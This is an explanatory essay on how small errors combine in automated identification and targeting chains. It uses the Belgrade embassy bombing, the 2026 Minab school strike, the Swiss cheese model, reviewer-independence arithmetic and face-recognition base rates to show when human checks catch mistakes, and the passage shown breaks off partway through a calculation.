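# How errors combine in automated identification and targeting, and when human checks catch them

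## The steps from record to action, and what a human check is meant to catch

Automated identification is the use of software to work out who a person is or what an object is. Armies use it to choose buildings and vehicles to attack, police forces use it to identify faces, and welfare agencies use it to pick out claimants they suspect of fraud. People review the output at one or more points before anyone acts on it, and the organisations usually cite that review as the safeguard. When a serious mistake still happens, investigators tend to find several modest errors behind it, such as an old address, a guess recorded as a finding, or a reviewer who assumed a colleague had checked. Officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry into the February 2026 missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, blamed an accumulation of smaller decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill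 chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

Information leads to action against a person or place in five steps. A record is the stored information about the person or place. An identification is the judgement that a person or object is a particular one, or belongs to a class such as "enemy aircraft". A briefing passes that judgement, by speech, message or screen, to people who did not make it. Someone then makes a decision, and the action follows. A human check is any point before the action at which a named person can stop or change it. Soldiers call their version of these steps the kill chain and divide it in various ways. In the United States, its reviewers have traditionally included intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews.

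### An invented case

Suppose a man with a gun robs a pharmacy. The local police have a record from an arrest six years ago, containing a photograph of a man named Lund and the address he gave. Software compares a still from the pharmacy's camera with every such photograph on file, scores each pair for similarity, and lists the pairs that score above a threshold the police have chosen. Lund's photograph scores highest. An analyst looks at the two pictures and thinks they show the same man. This is the identification, which her supervisor countersigns. The analyst messages the duty inspector, "Possible match, Lund, 14 Mill Street." The inspector tells the leader of an armed team that the pharmacy robber lives at 14 Mill Street. Those two messages are the briefing. The inspector decides on a dawn entry, the team leader reads the file and raises no objection, and the officers break down the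 door.

Four people have now looked at the case, and any of them could have stopped it. Whether they could have known to stop it depends on the information each of them had.

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the conflict-monitoring group Airwars and the AI Now Institute, describes a similar fictional military case. An analyst receives an intercepted text message in a dialect the analyst cannot read. Software has translated it, the duty translator is away, and the words "launching soon" set off an emergency protocol. Telephone records link the phone to a 30-year-old man. A scoring program rates him seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army, which meets the threshold. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms. Campaigners wrote this story, so it cannot show how often such things happen. But it places the human check realistically, after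 a translation, a phone registry and a score, none of which anybody could test in three minutes.

### Where the person stands

The software in both stories is a decision support system, which gathers information and recommends an identification or an action to a person, who decides. By the time the person sees a recommendation, the software has already selected the data that count and drawn inferences from them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), uses the term "quasi-automation" for cases where the person accepts the result mainly because a machine produced it. The habit of following a machine's advice when it is wrong is called automation bias. Researchers have studied it in many experiments, but it is hard to detect outside the laboratory. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that rates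 the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers went along with the program's recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate could be high because the recommendations were very good or because the officers were not paying attention.

Three standard phrases describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person intervenes. With a human out of the loop, it acts and no one can approve or stop the action. The Mill Street case has a human in the loop. If the software sent a patrol car and the inspector had two minutes to call it back, he would be on the loop. The difference is clearest when the inspector is busy or asleep, because the car then stays put if he is in the loop and goes if he is on it.

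US military policy has its own terms for roughly the same positions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected (in the loop), a supervised one lets the operator monitor and halt an attack (on the loop), and an autonomous one selects and engages targets without further intervention (out of the loop). The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard the government deliberately leaves flexible. It does not require a human in the loop or manual control of the weapon.

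The hardware also doesn't determine whether an operator is in the loop or on the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop. The same aircraft can fly under either rule, and a commander can change the rule without changing the hardware. American doctrine may be moving toward keeping operators on the loop. The Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April 2026, and according to a Bloomberg report that ran as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".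 A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

People in the same position can have very different amounts to do. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort arrangements by what the human's answer can change, using a route planner as an example. In trivial monitoring, the planner offers one route for the driver to accept or refuse. In an endpoint action, it offers several and the driver picks one. In involved interaction, the driver and planner work out the route together, with the driver's answers shaping each further step. Chiodo and colleagues argue for involved interaction where possible, because each exchange gives the person a view of what the machine is doing. They also acknowledge that after a long exchange it is much harder to tell whose contribution caused a bad result.

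Their example of trivial monitoring is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car drove itself while an employee sat at the wheel, ready to take over. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision and spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying the person as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a human reaction takes. The employee had been looking down throughout. She was certainly inattentive, but she had been expected to stay ready at the controls for 19 minutes with nothing to do, and the warning left her almost no time to act.

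### The failures to catch

A check at Mill Street might have to stop any of five things:

- The record is wrong or out of date. Lund moved away four years ago, and a family with no connection to him lives at number 14.
- The match is false. The man in the pharmacy only looks like Lund.
- The situation has changed since the identification. Lund did rob the pharmacy and did live there, but last night he gave himself up at another police station.
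- Information got lost on the way. The analyst wrote "possible match" and the armed team heard "the robber".
- The act would be unlawful or disproportionate even though the identification is right. Lund is at home, and so are three small children, and two officers could arrest him quietly on his way to work.

Each of these five problems takes different information to detect. The supervisor who compares the photographs again may well notice a false match, but won't learn from them that Lund has moved. A constable who watches the house for an hour might discover the family, but won't find out that the analyst had doubts. So an instruction to "review the case" doesn't specify which of the five problems the reviewer should look for, or what information to use.

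Better identification helps with every item except the last. In war, the principle of distinction requires an attacker to direct force only at military objectives, and proportionality forbids attacking even a genuine one if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy therefore calls for a person to determine that a weapon's use complies with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which an accurate match alone cannot establish.

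### How the errors combine

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The planners had meant to destroy the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. The process involved maps, databases and many reviewers, but no artificial intelligence. The case is useful because George Tenet, the director of the CIA, described it to Congress step by step.

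The CIA had a street address for the headquarters but needed coordinates to bomb it. According to *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999), none of the three maps the staff consulted showed the building, so an intelligence officer estimated its position with techniques the military teaches for locating distant objects on land. These techniques give only an approximate position and should not be used to aim bombs. The officer mistakenly chose the embassy, some 300 metres from the headquarters.

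The later steps did not catch the mistake. Staff checked the coordinates against several databases to see whether an embassy, a hospital or a school stood nearby. This was the right question to ask, but the databases still placed the Chinese embassy at the site it had left in 1996, about four miles away, so the search found nothing. A CIA statement on the bombing lists three databases without the correct location, those of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the government's mapping agency and the US European Command. American officials had visited the new embassy several times, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its address, but nobody had entered it in the databases.

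The proposed target was discussed at three meetings at the CIA, but nobody at them explained or questioned how the officer had found the building. The misidentification "took on the mantle of fact", in Tenet's words, and the file that went to the military carried no warning about the location. The officer's rough estimate had been converted into coordinates, which look equally exact whether they come from a survey or a guess.

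Reviewers at European Command and on the Joint Staff then assumed that the location was accurate. They checked the coordinates by comparing the target sheet with what a mapping analyst had put into the database. Tenet called this a circular process that left the whole review open to "a single point of data base failure". The CIA's staff had some reason to suppose that the military would validate the target, and the military had some reason to suppose that the CIA had located it.

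An intelligence officer with no part in the operation nearly caught the error. He heard of the target by chance and remembered reading, some years before, that the headquarters stood a block away. The official reviewers had no such knowledge from outside the file. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples. That evening he found information that supported his memory, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he got back on 7 May, the aircraft was already on its way. He tried to explain, though he never suspected that the building was an embassy, and the people in Naples understood him to mean that it might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target.

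This is the agency's own account, and Tenet had every motive to show that the bombing was an accident. But the House intelligence committee interviewed the parties to the telephone calls separately, and its chairman also blamed the confusion on miscommunication. Tenet probably didn't invent the faults he conceded, since they made the agency look bad.

Haste can also remove several checks at once. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a short explainer from the US government's agency for healthcare quality, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. To prevent it, hospitals mark left and right on X-rays in a standard way, have the surgeon sign the correct site on meeting the patient, and check the records and the mark again in the operating room. These are separate items on the hospital's checklist, but they all take time, so an emergency can undermine them together. The technician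 might mislabel the film, the surgeon might first meet the patient unconscious on the table, and the signing might be rushed or skipped.

### Reason's layers

The usual picture of how errors combine comes from the British psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes how a complex organisation protects itself with many layers of defence, such as alarms, people and procedures. Ideally each layer would be intact, but in practice they resemble slices of Swiss cheese, full of holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

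Reason traces the holes to two sources. Active failures are slips, mistakes and rule-breaking by the people directly doing the work, such as an analyst who misjudges a pair of photographs. Latent conditions, such as a police force's failure to update the addresses in its arrest files, come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and can lie dormant for years. Reason thought effort was better spent on latent conditions, because an organisation can find and fix them before anything goes wrong, whereas individual slips are hard to foresee.

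The model grew out of nuclear engineering. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace it to a pub in 1987, where the engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. They also cite critics of the model. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objects that "independence of the barriers is assumed", along with some randomness in whether the holes line up. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker warns that people who picture independent parts will try to perfect each part and neglect the system as a whole.

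Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason by arguing that critics look only at the famous drawing from 2000. A 1993 version had a separate arrow for management decisions that weaken the defences directly, and Reason said he never intended a scientific model that an experiment could refute. The 2000 article also lists time pressure and understaffing among the latent conditions, and either can open holes in several slices together. The objection is therefore fair to the drawing but not to Reason's text. But the drawing, which suggests that one more slice always helps, is what most people remember when they decide to add another approval.

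### What four reviews are worth

How much another slice helps is a matter of arithmetic. Take 1,000 wrong cases and four reviewers, and suppose that each reviewer stops 80% of the errors that reach them. (The 80% is made up, and generous for some tasks.) The first reviewer lets 200 through, the second 40, the third 8, and the fourth between one and two:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%.

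The multiplication holds only if the reviewers' misses are independent, so that an error the first reviewer missed is no harder than any other for the second to catch. Otherwise, the second figure in the calculation should be the chance that the second reviewer misses an error the first has already missed, and each later figure should likewise take all the earlier misses into account. Suppose the error is Lund's old address and all four reviewers read only the same file. None of the four has any way to notice it, so each of those chances is close to 1, their product is also close to 1, and nearly all of the 1,000 cases get through.

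Engineers call this kind of fault, which defeats several checks at once, a common cause. Most chains face both common-cause faults and independent errors. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 wrong cases come from a bad record that every reviewer relies on, and the other 900 are ordinary errors that each reviewer independently catches four times in five.

| Arrangement | Wrong cases that get through, out of 1,000 |
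|---|---|
| Four reviewers, all using the same record | about 101 |
| Five reviewers, all using the same record | about 100 |
| Four reviewers, one of whom also tests the record against a separate source and finds 80% of the bad ones | about 21 |

The fifth reviewer saves about one case. Giving an existing reviewer something else to look at saves 80.

Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal this. Each of the four in the top row stops 720 of the 1,000 wrong cases, or 72%. A manager who assumed their errors were independent would multiply the four miss rates of 28%, get 0.6%, and expect about six wrong cases to get through, when the actual number is about 101.

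Most real reviewers share some but not all of their information, and an organisation can arrange how much they share. A check is independent if it does not rely on the same information as the step it checks, or on knowing that step's answer. Two chains may each carry four signatures, yet one may stop all but 0.16% of the errors while the other stops almost none, and the paperwork would look the same. Anyone judging a check therefore needs to know what the reviewer looked at and where it came from before asking how many reviewers there were. At Mill Street, a constable who found out from the landlord who lives at number 14 now would have been more useful than a fifth signature.

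## Checking the record behind a target: the Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city of 80,000 people in southern Iran. The main American target database still classed the two-storey building as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. At Mill Street the police could have asked the landlord who lived there, and American planners had comparable ways of finding out what occupied the building in Minab.

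The Pentagon had still not published its report on the strike by 27 November, the Spanish news agency EFE reported in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, ordered the investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to run it. Investigators submitted their findings in April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*.

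Satellite pictures, video and lists of names establish what the building was and who died in it. But nearly all the information about what American analysts and commanders knew comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### The dead

The highest count, 168 children and 14 teachers, came from Iranian state media and appears in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Iranian officials also gave a figure of more than 175, which Stewart and Zengerle (2026) of Reuters still used in May. By then the county prosecutor had lowered the total to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus.

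Airwars (2026) compared the prosecutor's list with independent sources and at first could match 152 of the 156 entries. By 8 October the group had identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The lower totals are better founded because they rest on named individuals. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40% of the bodies were unidentifiable in the early stages, which may explain why the first counts were higher.

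### How a school stayed on the target list

The record was once correct. Satellite pictures described in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* show the building inside the IRGC compound in 2013. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. The Los Angeles Times reports that the building work ended in 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. This is the best-established part of the story because anyone can buy such pictures. An imagery analyst who compared pictures from 2013 and 2018 would have had good reason to question the record.

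The system did not prompt anyone to make that comparison. A former senior defence official explained in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that specialists designate a building as a target years in advance, with several layers of oversight, but may not look at the database entry again until someone considers a strike. Most of the scrutiny therefore comes at the start, when the entry is most likely to be right.

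In 2019, one analyst examining possible future targets in Iran saw that the site looked different and noted this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached a commander. An earlier New York Times report, which the Los Angeles Times cites, adds that the analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. CNN's sources also described a finding that stayed in a separate tool. All three newsrooms relied on unnamed people and may have talked to some of the same ones, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation.

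If the account is right, the analyst had already seen everything necessary, but the remark needed to reach the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) staff who maintain the database and the Centcom officers who use it. A link between the two systems, or a phone call followed by a correction, would have brought it to their attention.

The database is MIDB, the Modernized Integrated Database, which dates from the 1980s and often depends on staff entering data by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said it had "long-standing deficiencies". The Pentagon plans to replace it with MARS, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, which will automate more of the work, but the changeover is years behind schedule. Both systems are running, and MIDB is still the authoritative source under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in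 April 2026. At least two of the tools analysts use to write remarks about imagery have historically not been connected to MIDB.

Analysts reviewed the building several more times after 2019, according to the same people, and nobody updated the entry. Targeting officials used imagery that was seven years old. That dates it to 2019, two years after the walls and entrances were finished, so it should already have shown a soccer pitch at a site labeled as a naval facility, and a newer picture would not have added much. The reviewers needed an older picture for comparison and an instruction to check whether the label was still correct.

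CNN's sources, however, said that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets, including the data on the IRGC facility, was more than ten years old. Perhaps the text of the entry was older than the picture attached to it. But if the reviewers had only a picture from before the fence went up, only a newer one would have exposed the error, however carefully they checked. The Pentagon's investigators presumably know how old the picture was.

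Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts prompting users to verify old information again, and that senior commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). "It was obviously old info," one said. Analysts had been working through the records, but they checked mobile and higher-threat sites first and ran out of time before they reached this fixed site. That order is reasonable for finding missile launchers, which move, but it overlooks changes in who occupies a building. The commanders who approved the list could have caught the error without knowing about a school, by holding back any target with an alert until somebody had taken a fresh look.

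The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the scale of the attack left less time to settle the target list. The IRGC's naval division was near the top of Centcom's priorities. Staff loaded the Minab site, still with its old classification, into the Maven Smart System along with other candidates, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that Centcom officers then created the coordinates from the DIA's outdated data. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting similarly told the Washington Post, in a story also run by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the target list probably contained an intelligence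 error.

The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm might have assessed the site differently. The Biden administration had built up these teams after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. About 200 people once worked on reducing civilian harm across the Pentagon, according to ProPublica figures cited by Straight Arrow News. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut that number by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a handful of posts. At a press conference shortly after the war began, Hegseth criticised "stupid rules of engagement", Michigan Public (2026) reported.

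No member of the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Officials attribute this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such a review was routine, though never compulsory, and would have included mapping the civilian surroundings and estimating how many civilians were present. The officials were unsure whether that would have been enough. Its advantage over the other reviews was that someone mapping the civilians in a district might find a school there without first having a reason to doubt the target list. But even the old team of ten would have struggled to do this for 1,000 targets. It would have had to choose among them, and might not have chosen a site labelled as a naval facility.

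### What Maven did and did not do

American military staff now plan attacks in Maven, a program made by the US software company Palantir. It merges more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders, and staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. It can suggest targets and help rank ways of hitting them, taking account of factors such as fuel and munitions. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven also uses large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarise documents. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

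Maven sits between the original intelligence and the later stages of review, so reviewers depend heavily on the quality of the underlying entry. A lawyer or operations officer who opens a target in Maven sees a combined picture of it. If the underlying classification is ten years out of date, that picture can be complete and otherwise current but wrong about what the building is.

Officials involved in the investigation say that some people at Centcom relied too much on the program, some of whom expected it to flag stale information and inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is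 mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract.

Former military officials defended the program more strongly, telling Albergotti less than three weeks after the strike that the fault lay with the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs, and that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Software can process far more information than a team of analysts. A closer look at satellite pictures or a simple internet search would have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

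The officials have a strong case that the error began with analysts, who misclassified the site long before anyone loaded it into Maven. Their claim that AI would have caught the error depends on a reviewer requesting the check. They say human reviewers go over each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and send it for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images only if something seems odd. It is not known whether anyone requested a comparison for Minab, and reviewers who saw nothing odd would have had no reason to. The officials also say that most of the military's AI helps with unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab site was a fixed building that analysts had supposedly identified years before.

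The two sides' accounts are mostly compatible. People let the record go out of date, Palantir had not committed to checking it, and some of the staff believed Palantir's program was doing so. The CIA and the military left a similar gap in checking before the Belgrade bombing, when each had some reason to think the other had verified the location.

CNN's account is harder to fit in. If the target-development platform was already producing warnings about old data, nobody needed Maven to produce them. Perhaps the warnings did not carry over to the screens most staff used, or perhaps senior commanders saw them and the staff did not. If the warnings never reached the staff, the fault is in the software, but if commanders read and dismissed them, the rule about who may dismiss a warning needs to change.

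### The United Nations findings and the American response

On 17 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. The mission's members are independent experts appointed under the UN Human Rights Council, and their findings are not legally binding. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and ruled out both a stray missile and spillover damage from an attack on the IRGC compound.

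By the UN mission's account, the US aimed at the building, but the mission did not find that the planners knew it was a school. It found that they were reckless. The US acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", in the words quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was a military objective to be more than negligence. Some coverage has blurred this finding, such as Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) on Antiwar.com, which says the US "intentionally targeted a school building". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

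The mission also said that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not verified this adequately. The accounts of the Pentagon's investigation don't mention this intelligence. Both versions could be true if a report placed the commander at the naval facility and the database supplied the building. The planners would then have had both recent and old information, and the recent information may have made the whole file seem more current than it was. Checking whether the commander was there would also have meant looking at the site. But this reconstruction is a guess, and the mission's statement is the only source for the claim about the commander.

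The Trump administration rejected the report. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said that only the Iranian government had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and pointed out that the US had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council. The Pentagon declined to comment. President Trump had said in July that he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

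Admiral Cooper has said somewhat more. In May he told members of Congress that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base, and he linked the impact to an American attack. The UN mission found no evidence of any military use of the school and called it clearly identifiable as civilian. An active base next door would be consistent with that finding, and would help explain how a reviewer could look at recent activity in the area and feel reassured about a target that was outside the base.

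The investigation then stalled. In mid-July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported, citing three sources, that leaders had held off on ordering a standard review of the intelligence. That review would presumably have to establish who saw which picture and when. In the same week, 25 senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper asking for the full investigation, a version fit for public release and a plan to prevent a repetition, all by 20 July (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). Their letter takes its mentions of the 2019 remark and the dismissed warnings from press reports, so it adds political pressure but no further evidence for either.

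### The same fault in Belgrade

In 1999, the Americans bombed the Chinese embassy after mistaking its location for that of their intended target, a Yugoslav procurement headquarters. At Minab, they had accurate coordinates for the building in their files but were wrong about what it was. Checking the address on a map could have prevented the first error, but not the second.

In both cases the government already had information that would have stopped the attack. An intelligence report gave the embassy's new address, and an analyst had remarked on the Minab site. But the staff who prepared the attacks relied on databases that nobody had corrected, so searching them could not reveal the error.

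The similarity is discouraging, given how much software was developed in the 27 years between the two attacks. It also suggests that AI is not the main variable, since a stale entry led planners to bomb the embassy without any AI, and extensive use of AI did not prevent the bombing of the school.

### Checking a record before acting on it

Six checks could have exposed the error in the Minab entry. They take very different amounts of effort, and the easiest ones are weak if nobody has to act on the result.

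| Check | What it would have caught at Minab | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the last look | That the data were seven to ten years old | A commander can proceed anyway |
| Fresh source, compared with an old one | The wall, the separate entrance and the soccer pitch | The reviewer sees one picture and expects a base |
| Linked databases | The analyst's remark from 2019 | The remark arrives, but correcting the entry is nobody's job |
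| No-strike list | Probably nothing | It comes from the same database as the target list |
| Target vetting | The disagreement about what the building was | It is optional, and depends on someone finding the remark or a new picture |
| Comparison with public maps and listings | A school at or near the coordinates | The map is incomplete or wrong |

If CNN's sources are right, the system displayed a warning and the commanders went ahead. Software could instead keep a target off the approved list once its record passes a certain age, until a named person has examined a new source and written down what it was. The attacker would have fewer targets available on the first day of a war, and a commander who believes that speed saves his own side's lives will object. As a compromise, the commander could sign an override for a target that poses an immediate threat. A fixed building that analysts had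 put at the back of the queue because it was a low priority could hardly qualify.

Military staffs can't update every target record at once, so they have to decide which to check first. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, American intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand outdated targets there, and the critical information took more than a year. In the mid-2010s, some of the targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. For Iran, analysts prioritized records by threat and mobility. They could also have considered how much harm a wrong label would cause, which would have moved a building in a city up the list.

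An outsider would probably expect the no-strike list, which names places that forces must not attack, to protect a school. According to Pentagon doctrine, MIDB is the national database for all target lists and no-strike lists. Checking the no-strike list for Minab therefore meant consulting the same database that listed the building as a naval facility. The list could have helped only if someone had entered the school there separately, in which case a program could have detected the conflict between the two entries. Otherwise, the same error could make both lists wrong. A list of schools from a different source, such as an education ministry or a mapping company, would have been a more useful check.

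In target vetting, military officials review the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target after a command has assembled its list. They look at any new imagery and at disagreements over what the target is. Vetting was the existing procedure best suited to catching this error, because the 2019 remark was such a disagreement. Joint doctrine describes vetting as an "optional process", but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran, that it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom did vet targets before the war, but the investigation has raised questions about whether commanders followed the procedures. Even a diligent vetting team would have needed new imagery or access to the tool that held the remark. With only the MIDB entry, the team would have repeated the circular check that George Tenet described after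 Belgrade.

A computer can compare every target's coordinates with public maps, including targets that nobody doubts. Some targeting experts favour an automated check against sites such as Google Maps that would pass anomalies to a person, and the Pentagon announced a similar AI project in June. Public maps contain mistakes, and an enemy might label a barracks as a school, so a match with a civilian site should prompt a fresh look at the target rather than remove it automatically. At Minab, a fresh look would have been enough because it would have shown the playground.

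Palantir has since added a related function to Maven. It rechecks the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. It has already caught some anomalies, according to one person familiar with the work, but how many it misses is unknown. Its value in a case like Minab would depend on which sources it checks. The MIDB entry alone consistently described a naval facility, so there would have been nothing to flag. With access to the analyst's remark, a recent satellite picture or a public map, the function could have flagged a contradiction. Centcom's staff need to know which of these sources it uses, because some of them relied on Maven for this check before the function existed.

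## Weighing a machine match: base rates, look-alikes and arrests made on a face

The record behind the Minab strike misdescribed a building. But police can hold an accurate record, with the right name, address and photograph, and still arrest the wrong person because the photograph resembles the real offender. The man in the Mill Street pharmacy might only have looked like Lund. In each of the four American arrests described below, at least one person looked at the software's candidate and judged them to be the offender.

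### From a photograph to a score

Face recognition software finds the face in a picture and converts it into a string of numbers called a template. It then compares two templates and calculates a similarity score, which is higher for faces that are more alike. Manufacturers choose their own scales. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from NIST, the US government's standards institute, lists scales that run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100 and from 300 to 10,000. It also warns that a similarity score is not the probability of a match. A score of 93 out of 100 means two faces are very alike by that program's measure, but the chance that they belong to the same person also depends on how many faces the program searched and whether the right person was among them.

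Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, the score above which it reports a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more of the people it should find. When British officials scanned travellers at the port of Holyhead in November 2025, they set the threshold at 0.64 and aimed for a false alert rate of 0.1%, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. They scanned about 7,500 faces and got no false alerts. If the target rate was per face, it would have allowed seven or eight.

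Police and companies use the scores in three ways. In one-to-one comparison, a phone or passport gate compares a person's face with one stored picture to check whether they are who they claim to be. In a database search, software compares a detective's picture of an unknown person with every photograph on file. In live scanning, cameras compare each passer-by with a list of wanted people and raise an alert when a score exceeds the threshold.

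A face database search can apply a similarity threshold, in which case it may return nobody, or it can simply list the most similar faces in order for a person to review. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother of NIST calls the second mode "investigation". Detectives usually use this mode when they have a still from a security camera. It always puts somebody at the top of the list, even if the database has no photo of the offender.

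### Nine wrong alerts in Western Australia

Between 22 June and 31 October 2026, police in Western Australia took marked camera vans to 43 locations and compared passers-by with a list of people they were looking for. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts and 9 incorrect alerts. The police put the error rate at 0.00065% by dividing the incorrect alerts by the number of faces scanned. Dividing them by the number of alerts gives 3.1%, or about one alert in 32. The interim figures from September, in Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*, show a similar gap. Eight of 209 alerts were wrong, which is 3.8% of alerts but 0.0009% of the 905,117 faces scanned.

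The smaller figure is useful to a shopper who wonders whether she will be stopped by mistake if she walks past the van. Her risk was about 1 in 153,000. An officer at the van meets only the people who set off an alert, not the other million, so he needs the 3.1% figure.

That percentage depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common wanted people are in the crowd. The vans produced 283 correct alerts. If the police used the same equipment on crowds of the same size with only a tenth as many listed people, they would get about 28 correct alerts and the same 9 wrong ones. Roughly one alert in four would then be wrong, although the error rate per face would still be 0.00065%. An officer who had learned to trust the alerts in central Perth could be badly misled in a quiet town. In England, Essex Police had one wrong alert in 61 over 38 deployments, according to Biometric Update's *Essex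 Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*, but that share would also change with the crowd and the list.

Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia proposed another way to count errors. He argued that the true error rate will be known only when the 122 people arrested have been to court, and that it would be 50% if half of them were not convicted, as Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reports. Rowlings is right that dividing errors by all the faces scanned makes the system look better than it is. But a court decides whether someone committed an offence, while the software only suggests that the person by the van is the person on the list, so a match can be correct even if the court acquits the defendant. The results also omit misses, the listed people who walked past without setting off an alert,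 which is a more serious gap.

Police commissioner Col Blanch said that officers arrested none of the nine people and that each case ended in a conversation. Under the force's rules, an alert alone is not grounds for arrest, and an officer at the van can usually check one by comparing the person's driving licence with the name on the list. A detective can't check a database match this way. Lund's licence would confirm that he is Lund, which nobody doubted, but it wouldn't show who robbed the pharmacy.

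### Ten look-alikes in ten million

Apple puts the chance that a stranger's face will unlock someone's phone at about one in a million. Suppose a police program is equally good, so that it wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. Detectives use it to search 10 million photographs for an offender who isn't among them:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

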